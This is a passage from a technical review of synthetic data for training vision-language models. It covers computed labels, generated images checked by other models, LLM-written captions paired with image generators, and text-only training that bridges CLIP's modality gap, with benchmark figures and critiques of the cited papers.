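The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way and tested it on VSI-Bench, which asks about counts, sizes, distances and directions in videos of rooms. Its score rose from 31.1 to 46.1. When they trained it on votes instead of computed labels, its score fell from 31.1 to 18.8. Its average over nine benchmarks, most of which don't ask for measurements, also fell with votes, but by less, from 52.1 to 49.6.

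Voting may harm measurement questions most because the errors are consistent. A model that underestimates distances will do so in room after room, so voting makes the biased answer the label. Wilson and colleagues expect this kind of shared error to cause trouble. It may also explain why voting did much more damage here than in *Spatial-Zero*, where the training questions were all multiple-choice and mostly about relative positions.

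SpatialEvo describes its computed labels as free of noise, which is slightly too strong. The LLM can misidentify the object a question refers to, and the program then computes an exact answer to the wrong question.

### Computing answers from a parsed image

Most real images come without a scan or a drawing program. VQS, a method from Heakl and colleagues, has a VLM write a structured description of the image, called a parse, and fixed programs do the rest. A chart's parse lists its categories and values, a diagram's lists the labelled parts and arrows, and a photograph's lists the objects with their attributes, positions and relations.

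In one of the paper's examples, the parse of an infographic gives 1,334 for China and 340 for the United States. A program subtracts the second from the first, records 994 as the answer and produces the question "How much higher is China than U.S.?" The VLM then rewords the question but can't change the answer. People wrote 70 families of these question templates.

Next, a copy of the same model checks each fact that the program used separately, answering yes or no, and VQS drops the question if any answer is no. VQS also drops questions that the model can usually answer without the image, and questions that the solver always or never gets right. This last filter selects for medium difficulty, as MM-Zero does, but it doesn't make the labels less reliable, because they don't depend on how often the solver agrees with itself.

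People compared three kinds of labels on 500 questions and judged 94.4 per cent of the computed answers correct, against 76.4 per cent of the voted answers and 82.2 per cent of those chosen by a model acting as judge. But VQS, which computes the answers, kept only 76 per cent of the questions, while the other two methods kept over 90 per cent.

The arithmetic in VQS is reliable, so most errors come from the parse. With an untrained parser, 13.2 per cent of the answers were wrong, and a 2-billion-parameter solver trained on them averaged 58.0 per cent over ten benchmarks, below the 59.2 per cent it scored before training. VQS therefore trains the parser first. The parser describes each image four times, the checker counts how many claims in each description it can confirm, and the parser trains on the best description if it is clearly better than the average. This cut wrong answers to 3.9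 per cent and raised the solver's average to 62.4 per cent.

In both VQS and Spatial-Zero, an error rate of about 13 per cent in the labels cancelled the entire gain, although Wilson and colleagues found that a 30 per cent rate of random errors didn't change the direction of training. Their result is for text and covers single updates instead of whole training runs, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a low error rate is not enough if the errors follow a pattern, as they would if a parser regularly misread the same kind of arrow.

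Using the same model as parser and checker is a weakness. When Heakl and colleagues changed a number or a label in 247 claims, the checker rejected 244, so it doesn't approve everything. But altered claims may be easier to catch than the parser's own mistakes. Four other models also judged claims that the checker had accepted. The share rejected by at least two of them was 26.7 per cent for claims about diagram arrows, 8.3 per cent for claims about chart values and zero for claims about whether an object was present. These figures are not error rates, because the other models can also be wrong, but they suggest that VQS is less reliable for diagrams than its overall accuracy implies.

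### Approval by other models

When a text-to-image model draws the scene, the intended answer is set before the picture is made. Because there is no code or geometry to check, another model has to judge whether the picture matches that answer.

*VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the name of a skill, such as judging which object is closer. GPT-5.2 writes a question, its answer and a detailed image prompt that includes the facts behind the answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image draws the picture. The pipeline then turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "The red cube is to the left of the blue sphere", and Gemini 3 Pro checks whether the picture matches it. The pipeline can edit or regenerate a picture that fails, and it discards the example if the picture keeps failing. The checker is instructed to ignore minor details, so its approval covers only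 the tested fact.

The researchers audited 140 attempts by hand and found that the image generator had drawn the required fact correctly in 109 (78 per cent). Gemini 3 Pro accepted 100 pictures, of which 99 were correct, and rejected 30 wrong pictures and 10 correct ones. The 99 per cent accuracy of the accepted pictures is higher than the 94.4 per cent of VQS's computed answers, but the questions are simpler and the sample is small. Elsewhere, the paper shows a sailboat that the checker accepted as pointing left when its bow pointed right.

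Zhou and colleagues used the pipeline to make 10,000 questions covering ten visual skills. Training on them raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 66.0 to 76.5 per cent on CV-Bench-3D, which tests depth and distance, and from 35.3 to 42.0 on MMVP, where a model must answer correctly about both images in a pair. Its scores on general tests hardly changed. Llama 3.2 11B gained only 0.9 points on CV-Bench-3D, while MiMo-VL-7B gained 11.4. MiMo also rose from 50.5 to 81.6 on MMBench, a broad test that the data did not target, so part of its improvement may have come from learning to answer in the expected format.

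To measure the effect of checking, the researchers trained Qwen on 1,000 examples about orientation, either checked or unchecked. The model scored 0.3 to 2.6 points higher on the five reported benchmarks when trained on the checked examples than on the unchecked ones. After training on the unchecked examples, it scored lower on three of the five than it had before this training.

The method also worked without a strong checker. In another version, an open image generator drew the pictures and Qwen2.5-VL-3B approved them for its own training. The model still reached 75.2 per cent on CV-Bench-3D. This works better than voting, probably because the label comes from GPT-5.2's prompt. A weak checker can let a bad picture through, but it can't replace the intended answer with a mistake it often makes. It can also reject correct pictures that it misreads, which are the examples it would learn most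 from.

In *R1-SyntheticVL* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues aim for harder problems in mathematics, science and chart reading. They use GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 as both writers and judges. The models start from an existing problem or a task description, then change the numbers, swap what is known and unknown, add an element or move the same reasoning to a new setting. Nano Banana Pro, Google's more advanced image generator, draws the result.

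Each of the four judges then tries to solve the problem. The pipeline drops the problem only if none of them reaches the intended answer. If only some do, it keeps the problem and uses the disagreement to guide the writers towards harder ones.

This rule is lenient, because disagreement can also mean that the intended answer is wrong. If each of the four judges independently had a 10 per cent chance of making the same mistake, about 34 per cent of the wrong answers would survive (1 − 0.9⁴). The real share could be higher, because the judges include the models that wrote the problems. DeepSeek-R1 also reads only text, so a problem that it alone solves may not need the picture.

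Despite this, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 20,000 of these problems raised its average over eight scores from 48.1 to 52.0, and its score on MathVista, a visual mathematics test, from 68.2 to 75.6. Ablations on MathVista suggest that the choice of image generator matters at least as much as the judging. Using Nano Banana Pro directly, without the four-model pipeline, raised the score to 70.8, while pictures from the earlier Nano Banana and from Stable Diffusion lowered it to 67.9 and 66.3. Having several models write the problems raised the score to 73.0, adding the judges raised it to 74.6, and steering towards harder problems raised it to 75.6.

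Zhou and colleagues used the earlier Nano Banana with good results. Each of their questions depended on one visible fact, such as which object is closer, and a checker removed most of the failures. A geometry problem can depend on every line and label in the figure, so one misplaced line can make the intended answer wrong.

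## Pairing a caption writer with an image generator

For natural scenes, which code can't draw convincingly, developers choose a concept such as "dairy cattle", have an LLM write a caption that contains it, and have a text-to-image model illustrate the caption. They then discard pairs that match poorly and train on the rest.

*Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to train an image encoder, SynCLR. Llama 2 wrote 150 million captions based on class names from existing image collections, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated four images for each caption. The encoder learned to give similar vectors to images generated from the same caption. With one extra layer trained to classify ImageNet photographs, SynCLR reached 80.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.2 per cent for a CLIP encoder of the same size.

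The captions had to be plausible. When Tian and colleagues combined objects with random places, they got scenes such as a blue whale in a football field. Backgrounds suggested by GPT-4 raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 points, depending on the training method. SynCLR produces only image vectors, whereas a VLM also has to learn to describe images in words.

### How Synth² makes a pair

Synth², from Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to a VLM. Its object names come from ImageNet-21k, a large catalogue of image categories. Google's Gemini Pro writes the captions, using a prompt that rules out "fluffy, poetic language".

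The image generator works with tokens instead of pixels. A network called a VQ-GAN divides a 256-by-256-pixel picture into a 16-by-16 grid and represents each square by one of the 8,192 standard vectors in its codebook. The picture becomes a sequence of 256 code numbers, much as a sentence is a sequence of words. A decoder can turn the codes back into pixels.

During training, the generator receives a caption and a picture's codes with about 64 per cent of them hidden, on average, and it has to predict the hidden ones. If y is the caption, M the set of hidden positions and zₜ the correct code at position t, the loss is

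L_image = −Σ_{t ∈ M} log p(zₜ | y, visible codes).

Each code adds 0.69 to the loss if the generator gave the correct value a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. To draw a new picture, the generator starts with all 256 codes hidden and fills them in over 24 rounds, keeping its most confident predictions first.

The VLM uses the same VQ-GAN as its image encoder, so it can read the generator's codes directly. It looks up the vector for each code, and a small network condenses the 256 vectors into 64. A frozen LLM with 400 million parameters draws on these through trainable layers as it writes the caption. For an image x and a caption of L tokens, the loss is

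L_VLM = −Σ_{l=1}^{L} log p(yₗ | y₁, …, yₗ₋₁, x).

Sharifzadeh and colleagues write both losses as products of probabilities, with no logarithm or minus sign. Minimising those products would make the correct tokens less likely. This is presumably a notation error, because they call the losses cross-entropy in the text, and the sums above are written that way.

Without the shared codes, the generator would have to decode each picture into pixels and the VLM would have to encode it again. Skipping both steps raised training speed by 25 per cent, from 1.66 to 2.08 steps a second, and barely changed the scores. The VLM trained on codes scored 25.9 for captions of COCO photographs and 50.1 on VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, while the one trained on pixels scored 26.0 and 49.9.

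The shared encoder doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much either. In a separate comparison, a larger version of the VLM, with 890 million parameters, scored 40.9 on COCO captions, while a 920-million-parameter model with an encoder trained in the style of CLIP scored 41.3.

### Same images, different text

Synth²'s generator and VLM trained on the same 10.1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions v2, a web collection, so any gain from the generated images can't come from extra photographs the generator had seen. The generator can still contribute new combinations. For example, if it has learned from separate photographs what cattle and snow look like, it may be able to draw cattle in snow.

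But the caption writer, Gemini Pro, had learned from far more than those 10.1 million pairs, and its captions pass on some of that knowledge. One of them describes a small white bowl filled with "a light yellow, creamy substance known as aioli". A generator that had never encountered the word "aioli" could still draw a bowl of something yellow and creamy, and the VLM would learn from Gemini what aioli looks like.

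The control therefore isolates the contribution of the images but not of the whole pair. It would be useful to compare this with real photographs that Gemini has captioned in the same style. If a VLM trained on those pairs did as well, the captions would be mostly responsible for the result.

### One million invented pairs

To test fully synthetic pairs, Sharifzadeh and colleagues trained one VLM on the 10.1 million real pairs alone and three others on those pairs plus a million more. The extra million were either synthetic or sampled from one of two large web collections, WebLI and LTIP. They then had each VLM caption photographs from COCO and Flickr30k and answer questions from VQAv2 and from OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge.

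They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that several people wrote for the same image. It counts every run of one to four words and gives more weight to runs that are rare across the whole collection, so "grazing" counts for more than "on a". For each run length n, the weighted counts form a vector gₙ. Apart from a scaling factor, the score of a caption c is

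CIDEr(c) = average over n = 1 to 4 and all human captions s of cos(gₙ(c), gₙ(s)).

Good models score above 100 on the usual CIDEr scale after fine-tuning on COCO. The scores below are much lower because these VLMs were not trained on COCO's captions, and a correct description scores low on CIDEr if its wording differs from the reference captions. The first two score columns are CIDEr and the next two are percentages.

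| Added to 10.1M real pairs | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | Captions in five largest clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.1 | 12.7 | 29.1 | 32.4 | – |
| 1M synthetic pairs | 25.9 | 17.3 | 31.1 | 34.0 | 57.7% |
| 1M WebLI pairs | 24.4 | 14.9 | 30.6 | 33.9 | 69.8% |
| 1M LTIP pairs | 23.4 | 13.8 | 30.3 | 32.9 | 83.0% |

The synthetic pairs helped most on all four tests, although their lead over WebLI on OK-VQA was only 0.1 points. The VLM with synthetic pairs also matched the baseline's final COCO score in about a third of the training steps, and this pattern held across three random seeds.

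Sharifzadeh and colleagues think the synthetic captions worked better because they cover subjects more evenly. They turned the captions from all three sources into embeddings, sorted these into 20 clusters and measured how each source was spread across them. The last column of the table shows how much of each source fell into its five largest clusters. They also calculated the entropy of the spread,

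H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of captions in cluster k. A perfectly even spread over 20 clusters would give 4.32. The synthetic captions reached 3.81, WebLI 3.43 and LTIP 2.92, which correspond to even spreads over about 14, 11 and 8 clusters.

The order is the same as in the test scores, but there are only three sources, and their captions also differ in other ways. Gemini's captions describe the scene in plain language, as COCO's do, whereas web text often doesn't. This could explain why the synthetic pairs' lead was clearer on captioning than on question answering. Choosing a million evenly spread pairs from WebLI would have tested the effect of diversity more directly.

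*SynthCLIP* (Hammoud, Itani and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the effect of balancing the concepts in the captions. It trained CLIP from scratch on generated image–caption pairs, with captions based on a list of 500,000 concepts. LLM captions tend to mention common things whatever the topic, so a caption about a bird will often include a tree. Sampling the captions to give rare concepts more weight raised the average score for finding the right image for a caption to 33.9, from 31.2 with random sampling, using 3 million pairs in both cases.

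But the choice of concepts mattered more than the balance. When Hammoud and colleagues used only the 40,000 concepts that appeared in the captions of a real web collection, the score rose to 37.1, while 40,000 random concepts gave 31.8. The concepts from real captions probably resembled the test subjects more closely. ImageNet-21k may have given Synth² a similar advantage, since it lists things that people had already chosen to photograph and label.

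Another practical benefit of this route is control over which concepts the data covers. Hammoud and colleagues picked ten classes that were on their concept list but never appeared in the captions of a real collection of 8.8 million pairs. A CLIP model trained on the real pairs recognised 44.2 per cent of the test images from these classes, while one trained on the same number of generated pairs recognised 60.0 per cent.

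### Real captions with generated images

In another experiment, Sharifzadeh and colleagues kept the human-written captions of LTIP and WebLI and replaced the photographs with generated images. This measures how well the generated images stand in for real ones. All the VLMs in the table also trained on the original 10.1 million real pairs.

| Added captions | Images | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
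|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.1 | 12.7 | 29.1 | 32.4 |
| LTIP | Generated | 28.7 | 16.7 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| LTIP | Real | 27.6 | 20.9 | 36.7 | 38.1 |
| WebLI | Generated | 27.6 | 18.1 | 34.1 | 34.7 |
| WebLI | Real | 30.7 | 21.1 | 36.2 | 38.5 |
| Both | Generated | 33.4 | 20.8 | 35.3 | 36.1 |
| Both | Real | 35.3 | 23.4 | 37.9 | 39.4 |

With LTIP's captions, generated images beat real ones on COCO, 28.7 to 27.6. Sharifzadeh and colleagues suggest that this is because the generator can draw a new picture each time a caption is used, instead of reusing one photograph. But WebLI's captions should have benefited in the same way, and real images won there by 3.1 points. Real images also won every comparison on the other three tests, so the LTIP result on COCO looks like an exception.

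With both sets of captions, generated images still produced 86 per cent of the gain that real images gave on COCO, 76 per cent on Flickr30k, 70 per cent on VQAv2 and 53 per cent on OK-VQA. One likely reason the share falls across these benchmarks is that a photograph contains details its caption leaves out, such as the make of a tractor, and the questions are often about such details. The generator can fill them in only from what it learned from its own 10.1 million pairs.

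Sharifzadeh and colleagues also trained a VLM on all three sources of generated images. Without fine-tuning, it scored 35.4 on COCO, ahead of SimVLM's 32.2, but after fine-tuning SimVLM led by 143.3 to 131.3. The researchers count 10.1 million real examples for their model and 1.1 billion for SimVLM. Their model used fewer photographs, but it still needed hundreds of millions of human-written captions from WebLI and LTIP, which that count leaves out.

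When photographs are already available, writing new captions for them may be more useful than generating new images. Hammoud and colleagues tried both with a web collection of 3 million image–caption pairs. Having LLaVA write new captions for the photographs raised CLIP's score for finding the right caption by 19.5 points, a larger gain than they got from generating new images for the original captions.

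### Filtering with CLIPScore

Synth² trains on all the images its generator draws, whereas *SynthVLM* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) generates ten times as many images as it needs and keeps the best. Its captions come from existing datasets, where people or a captioning model wrote them for real images. ChatGPT and statistical checks remove advertisements, repetitive text and bad grammar. The pipeline then keeps the 40 per cent of captions that best match their original images by CLIPScore, leaving a million.

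Stable Diffusion XL draws a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels for each caption. For a picture I and its caption C, the selection score is

S = cos(I, C) + 0.5 × SSIM(I, I′).

The first term is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the picture and its caption, without the factor of 2.5 in the original CLIPScore. The second term measures how much the picture degrades when it is shrunk to the 336 by 336 pixels that the VLM's encoder accepts. I′ is the picture after being shrunk and enlarged again, and SSIM is a standard measure of the similarity between two images, which equals 1 when they are identical. The 100,000 pairs with the highest scores form the training set.

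The second term, SSIM, had more influence on which images were kept than the match with the caption did. Filtering raised the average CLIP similarity from 0.34 to 0.36 and the average SSIM from 0.78 to 0.86. With its weight of 0.5, SSIM contributed 0.04 of the increase in S, and CLIP similarity contributed 0.02. Shrinking damages smooth pictures least, so the filter probably favours images with plain surfaces over ones with fine texture.

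The generated images seem to match their captions well. When people compared 1,000 of them with the original web images, they preferred the generated one 758 times. The web images sometimes had watermarks, and some of their captions were wrong. One caption mentions a name plate, but the photograph shows a book.

SynthVLM pre-trained LLaVA-1.5 on the 100,000 pairs instead of the usual 558,000 real ones. This stage adjusts only the connector. Both this version and the standard one were then instruction-tuned on LLaVA's standard set of 665,000 examples, so most of their visual training was the same. The table gives scores in per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model on four tests, including VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people. The last two rows are for versions that left out one step of the pipeline.

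| Pre-training data | VQAv2 | GQA | MMBench | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's 558,000 real pairs | 78.7 | 62.5 | 65.3 | 49.9 |
| 100,000 generated, filtered | 79.4 | 63.1 | 66.8 | 49.3 |
| 100,000 generated, unfiltered | 79.1 | 62.2 | 63.5 | 50.2 |
| 100,000 without image generation | 79.3 | 62.9 | 66.2 | 46.8 |

SynthVLM beat the original LLaVA on most tests with 18 per cent as many pre-training pairs, although the differences were small. But a version without generated images, which presumably used the captions' original pictures, also beat LLaVA on three of four tests. It gained 0.6 points on VQAv2, compared with 0.7 for the full method, and 0.9 points on MMBench, compared with 1.5. Much of the improvement therefore came from using a small, well-chosen set rather than from generating images. On those three tests, training on unfiltered generated images gave worse results than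 training without generated images.

VizWiz was the exception, as the version with generated images scored higher there than the version without them, and filtering lowered the score slightly. Each version was run only once, so a difference of about one point could easily be chance.

CLIPScore is weak on counting and arrangement, so it also misses some drawing errors, such as a fourth cow when the caption describes three. Zhou and colleagues' VisionFoundry avoids this problem by having a VLM check one stated fact in each picture.

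Another solution is to correct the caption instead of discarding the picture. Hammoud and colleagues had LLaVA recaption their generated images, and the new captions left out objects that the generator had failed to draw, such as a bench. This raised the average score for finding the right image by 9.6 points, more than balanced sampling did. The new captions can contain LLaVA's mistakes, but at this scale the corrections outweighed them.

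### Better-looking images can make worse training data

Synth² used a generator with modest training, and SynCLR and SynthCLIP used Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022. Newer generators follow prompts more closely and produce more realistic images, but those images aren't always more useful for training. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025. Each model generated 100,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes, and the researchers trained an image classifier on each set and tested it on real photographs.

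When the prompt was just the class name, training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave an accuracy of 45.5 per cent, while training on images from Qwen-Image, the newest generator, gave 9.9 per cent. Training on the same number of real photographs gave 73.0 per cent. Generators with higher CLIPScores tended to produce worse training data.

The newer models' images were individually convincing but too similar to one another. They often showed the object in the centre of the frame against a plain or blurred background. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognised 97.9 per cent of new pictures from the same generator, so it had learned its training data well, but those pictures had too little of the variation found in real photographs.

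More detailed prompts helped, especially with the newer generators, though fine texture remained poor. This makes the caption writer more important, because a caption that specifies the setting, the angle and the other objects forces the generator away from its usual picture. But Adamkiewicz and colleagues got their detailed prompts by having GPT-4.1 nano describe real training photographs, so the variety in those prompts came from the photographs. An LLM that invents captions has to supply that variety itself.

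These results come from classifiers, and a VLM trained on long captions may be less affected. The best generator also depends on the task. R1-SyntheticVL's geometry problems needed precise drawing, but for photographs of cattle, variety matters more than the exact position of each cow.

A developer can also get more variety by generating several pictures from each caption. In *PolyGen*, Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP models on 500,000 generated images, varying the number of pictures per caption. Compared with 500,000 captions illustrated once each, 125,000 captions illustrated four times by a single generator raised a combined score by 14.1 per cent. Using four different generators raised it by 19.0 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from repeated drawing, which fits Sharifzadeh and colleagues' suggestion that changing the picture helps, although Brusini and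 colleagues credit the mix of generators, which they expected to stop the model from learning any one generator's quirks.

### Sets with tens of millions of images

SynthVLM and the fully synthetic part of Synth² are small by pre-training standards. Synth² lists its limit of a million pairs as a weakness and suggests trying about 700 million. The closest evidence for training at that scale comes from SynthCLIP, which reached 30 million pairs. Generating its images took about 7,500 GPU-hours, at 0.9 seconds per image on one data-centre GPU.

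On a combined score over five kinds of task, SynthCLIP needed 30 million generated pairs to match a model trained on 8.8 million real ones. With equal amounts of data, the model trained on generated pairs did worse, by 5.6 per cent at 3 million pairs and 15 per cent at 8.8 million. The model trained on 30 million generated pairs was better than the real-data model at matching images with captions, but worse at recognising ImageNet classes without further training, scoring 30.5 per cent compared with 33.6. After brief further training on the real pairs, it scored 9.3 per cent higher overall than the real-data model.

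More recent large sets are mostly used to train models that generate images. *Vision as a Dialect* (2025) describes 23 million generated images for a model that both interprets and draws pictures. Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM, described real photographs, and FLUX.1-schnell, a fast image generator, drew new pictures from those descriptions and from users' prompts. As with ChartGen's redrawn charts, errors in describing the original did little harm, because the new picture replaced it.

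*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) released 103.8 million image–text pairs for training text-to-image models. Three generators made 13.8 million of the images, about 13 per cent, from prompts that an LLM had expanded. Generating those images took 2 to 3 per cent of the project's computing time, while recaptioning the collection with several VLMs took 79 per cent.

Aubin and colleagues trained small image generators on different mixtures of real and generated ImageNet-style pictures to see how much synthetic data a training set can hold. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the overall statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones. The distance was 8.1 with only real images, 7.2 with 75 per cent synthetic images and 15.0 with only synthetic ones. A measure of variety stayed at about 0.59 up to 75 per cent synthetic images,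 then dropped to 0.47. These figures are for image generators, so a VLM might tolerate a different share of synthetic data.

Even a realistic generated image can differ from a photograph in ways that affect an image encoder. *GMAIL* (2026) therefore adds a step before VLM training in which the model learns to align the embeddings of generated images with those of real ones.

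## Training on text embeddings in place of images

A developer can avoid making images by training a VLM on captions alone. The captions' embeddings replace image embeddings in CLIP's shared space for text and images, so the VLM may not receive an image embedding until someone tests it on a photograph.

In *I can't believe there's no images!*, Gu, Clark and Kembhavi (2022) developed this idea into a method called CLOSE. CLIP's text encoder turns a caption into an embedding, a vector of length 1, and a linear layer converts the embedding into four inputs for T5, a small language model. For captioning, T5 learns to reproduce the caption from its embedding. For question answering, T5 receives the embedding along with a question about the scene. At test time, CLIP's image encoder replaces the text encoder and nothing else changes. Gu and colleagues kept CLIP frozen because training one encoder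 further could spoil its match with the other.

### Why a plain swap fails

CLIP's image and text embeddings match less closely than replacing one with the other requires. On COCO, the average cosine similarity between a photograph and its own caption was only 0.26, while two unrelated captions averaged 0.35. CLIP's training permits this mismatch, called the modality gap, because it only requires a photograph to be closer to its own caption than to other captions.

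A two-dimensional example shows the harm. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and a length of 1, which the example ignores.

| | Dog | Cat | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Photograph | (1.8, 4.2) | (0.2, 3.8) | (1, 4) |

The first number mostly separates dogs from cats, and the second mostly separates captions from photographs. The dog caption is 2 units from the cat caption but 3.2 units from the dog photograph.

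Suppose a model learns from the two captions to tell dogs from cats. The rule "dog if the first number is above 1" works on both captions and both photographs. The rule "dog if the first number is larger than the second" fits the captions equally well, so the model could learn this rule instead. But it labels the dog photograph a cat, because 1.8 is less than 4.2.

### Adding noise to the caption

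CLOSE's repair is to add random noise to each caption's embedding t during training:

t′ = (t + w·ε) / |t + w·ε|,

where ε is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution and w sets the amount of noise. Dividing by the length makes the result a vector of length 1 again.

The example uses w = 0.5 and leaves out the division. Noise of (−0.4, 0.7) moves the dog caption to (1.6, 1.7). The first rule still gives "dog", but the second now gives "cat". Over many random draws, the first rule is wrong about 2 per cent of the time and the second about 8 per cent, so training favours the rule that also works on photographs. Much more noise would also hide the difference between dogs and cats.

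Gu and colleagues used w = 0.08. Their CLIP embeddings have 768 numbers, so the noise has a typical length of 0.08 × √768 ≈ 2.2, more than twice the embedding's own length. The model can still recover the caption's meaning because the noise is spread over all 768 dimensions and is small along any one direction.

The table compares CLOSE with the same model trained on images. The caption scores are CIDEr and the others are percentages. In visual entailment, the model must decide whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither.

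| Training | COCO captions | News captions | Visual entailment | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no noise | 16.4 | 32.1 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Text, w = 0.08 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 75.9 | 59.6 |
| Text, w tuned for each task | 95.4 | 80.8 | 75.9 | 61.9 |
| Images | 113.2 | 105.7 | 77.7 | 65.4 |

Noise greatly improved captioning but barely affected question answering. A likely reason is that, without noise, a captioner can learn to recover a caption's exact wording from its embedding, which is useless for photographs. When Gu and colleagues trained the model to write a different caption of the same scene, the captioning score without noise rose from 16.4 to 68.7. This requires several captions per scene, which COCO has. Tuning the noise required some real images with captions or answers.

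A language model can write the captions. Gu and colleagues had GPT-J, an early open LLM, write 100,000 captions from keywords and examples taken from COCO. A captioner trained on them scored 78.9 on CIDEr, compared with 98.4 for one trained on COCO's own captions. Captions from OpenAI's Curie cost about $100 and gave a score of 69.0. Part of the shortfall came from differences in style that CIDEr penalises, such as Curie writing "cellphone" where COCO usually has "cell phone".

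### Shifting the mean

The other repair moves every caption embedding by the difference between the mean image embedding μ_I and the mean text embedding μ_T:

t′ = t − μ_T + μ_I.

In the example, this difference is (0, 3). Adding it moves the dog caption from (2, 1) to (2, 4), only 0.3 units from the dog photograph. The remaining distance is specific to that pair, so no single shift can remove it for every pair. Estimating the two means requires a set of captions and a set of images, but the captions don't have to describe those images.

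When Gu and colleagues added this shift to the noise, the average similarity between photographs and their captions rose from 0.26 to 0.62, but the captioning score fell slightly, from 94.4 to 92.8. Accuracy on VQA-E, a set of questions that the captions can answer, rose only from 64.3 to 64.7 per cent. Gu and colleagues suggest that noise had already taught the model to ignore such shifts. This is consistent with the noise being larger than the shift, with a length of about 2.2 compared with 0.8.

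Fonseca, Martins and Rocha (2025), in *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction*, got a much larger benefit. Their captioner, TOMCap, looks up the four most similar captions in a store of 16 million and gives them to GPT-2 along with the embedding. It also matches the spread of the two kinds of embedding. For each dimension d, with standard deviations σ_T for text and σ_I for images,

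t′_d = (t_d − μ_T,d) × σ_I,d / σ_T,d + μ_I,d.

With noise but no correction, TOMCap scored 79.3 on COCO captions. Correcting the mean raised the score to 102.2, and also correcting the spread raised it to 103.4. Fonseca and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to better caption retrieval. Their other tests support this, because TOMCap scored 101.6 with the retrieved captions alone and 76.6 with the embedding alone. The image statistics came from Flickr30k photographs, without their captions.

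Shifting and rescaling the embeddings still leaves part of the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that moving embeddings by the average difference changes their distribution in arbitrary ways. *Anisotropic Modality Align* attributes the main obstacle to differences concentrated in a few directions rather than to the overall shift. Gu and colleagues' experiment with CLOSE supports this. They measured how photographs and captions differed in 30,000 COCO pairs and gave the noise the same mean and the same pattern across dimensions. This raised the captioning score from 94.3 to 106.5, compared with 113.2 for training on images. When they used 100,000 pairs from the web instead, the score reached only 95.1, so the pairs have to resemble the test data.

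### Unicorn: a VLM trained without images

CLOSE and TOMCap use small language models for particular tasks. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Only Data Synthesis for Vision Language Model Training*, trained a general VLM, Unicorn-8B, without using an image in either pre-training or instruction tuning. They made its data in three stages:

1. An LLM expanded short captions from existing image datasets into 1.2 million detailed ones, with an average length of about 130 words.
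2. An LLM turned 471,000 of these into instruction examples with several turns of questions and answers.
3. A text encoder turned the captions into embeddings, and the researchers subtracted the mean text embedding from each.

They first trained a connector with Llama 3 8B frozen, then trained both together on the instruction examples. At test time, they subtracted the mean image embedding from each photograph's embedding, which has the same effect as shifting the captions. In the two-dimensional example, the dog caption becomes (1, 0) and the dog photograph becomes (0.8, 0.2), so they are still 0.3 apart.

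Estimating the shift therefore requires no images during training, but it does during testing, and Yu and colleagues used the mean of the test images themselves. Someone with a single photograph would have to take the mean from another collection. Unicorn also depends on images indirectly, because its encoder, LLM2CLIP, builds on CLIP's training with image–text pairs, and because its original captions described real pictures.

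The table compares Unicorn with two VLMs trained on real images. The MME columns are points and the others are percentages.

| Model | MMBench | ScienceQA | MME cognition | MME perception | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicorn-8B, means not subtracted | 52.4 | 69.6 | 256.7 | – | – |
| Unicorn-8B | 60.0 | 71.3 | 291.0 | 841.0 | 25.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.1 | 68.4 | 267.9 | – | – |
| ShareGPT4V-13B | 68.5 | 71.2 | 303.2 | 1,618.7 | 64.8 |

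Yu and colleagues call Unicorn comparable to or better than leading VLMs, but the evidence for this is weak. An LLM can answer many of ScienceQA's school science questions from general knowledge, and Unicorn has a newer LLM than LLaVA-1.5. The MME cognition scores are even weaker evidence, because all these models scored around chance or below. MME has two yes-or-no questions about each image, and the score for each subtask is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both answers correct. Guessing therefore gives an average of 50 + 25 = 75 points per subtask, or 300 over the four cognition subtasks.

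Guessing would earn 750 points on MME's ten perception subtasks. Unicorn scored 841, and ShareGPT4V scored about 1,619. Unicorn did better at naming the main subject of a photograph. When choosing from four similar labels, such as species, it was right 46.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.5 per cent without the mean subtraction and 25 per cent for guessing.

### Cost, and bringing real images back

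Yu and colleagues put the cost of Unicorn's captions at $0.0003 each in LLM fees, compared with $0.00684 for ShareGPT4V's captions of real images. For 1.2 million captions, the total is roughly $370 instead of $8,500. Generation took 12 days instead of 44, and the data took up 4 GB instead of 109 GB.

A later paper with the same lead author, *Modality Gap–Driven Subspace Alignment Training Paradigm For Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yu, Xin and colleagues, 2026), reaches a very different figure. It prices several datasets at GPT-5's rates. Unicorn's data comes to $1,893, about four times the cost of short captions for a million real images. A million short captions written without images cost $176. Text is therefore cheaper than image–text pairs only if the captions are short or the LLM is inexpensive.

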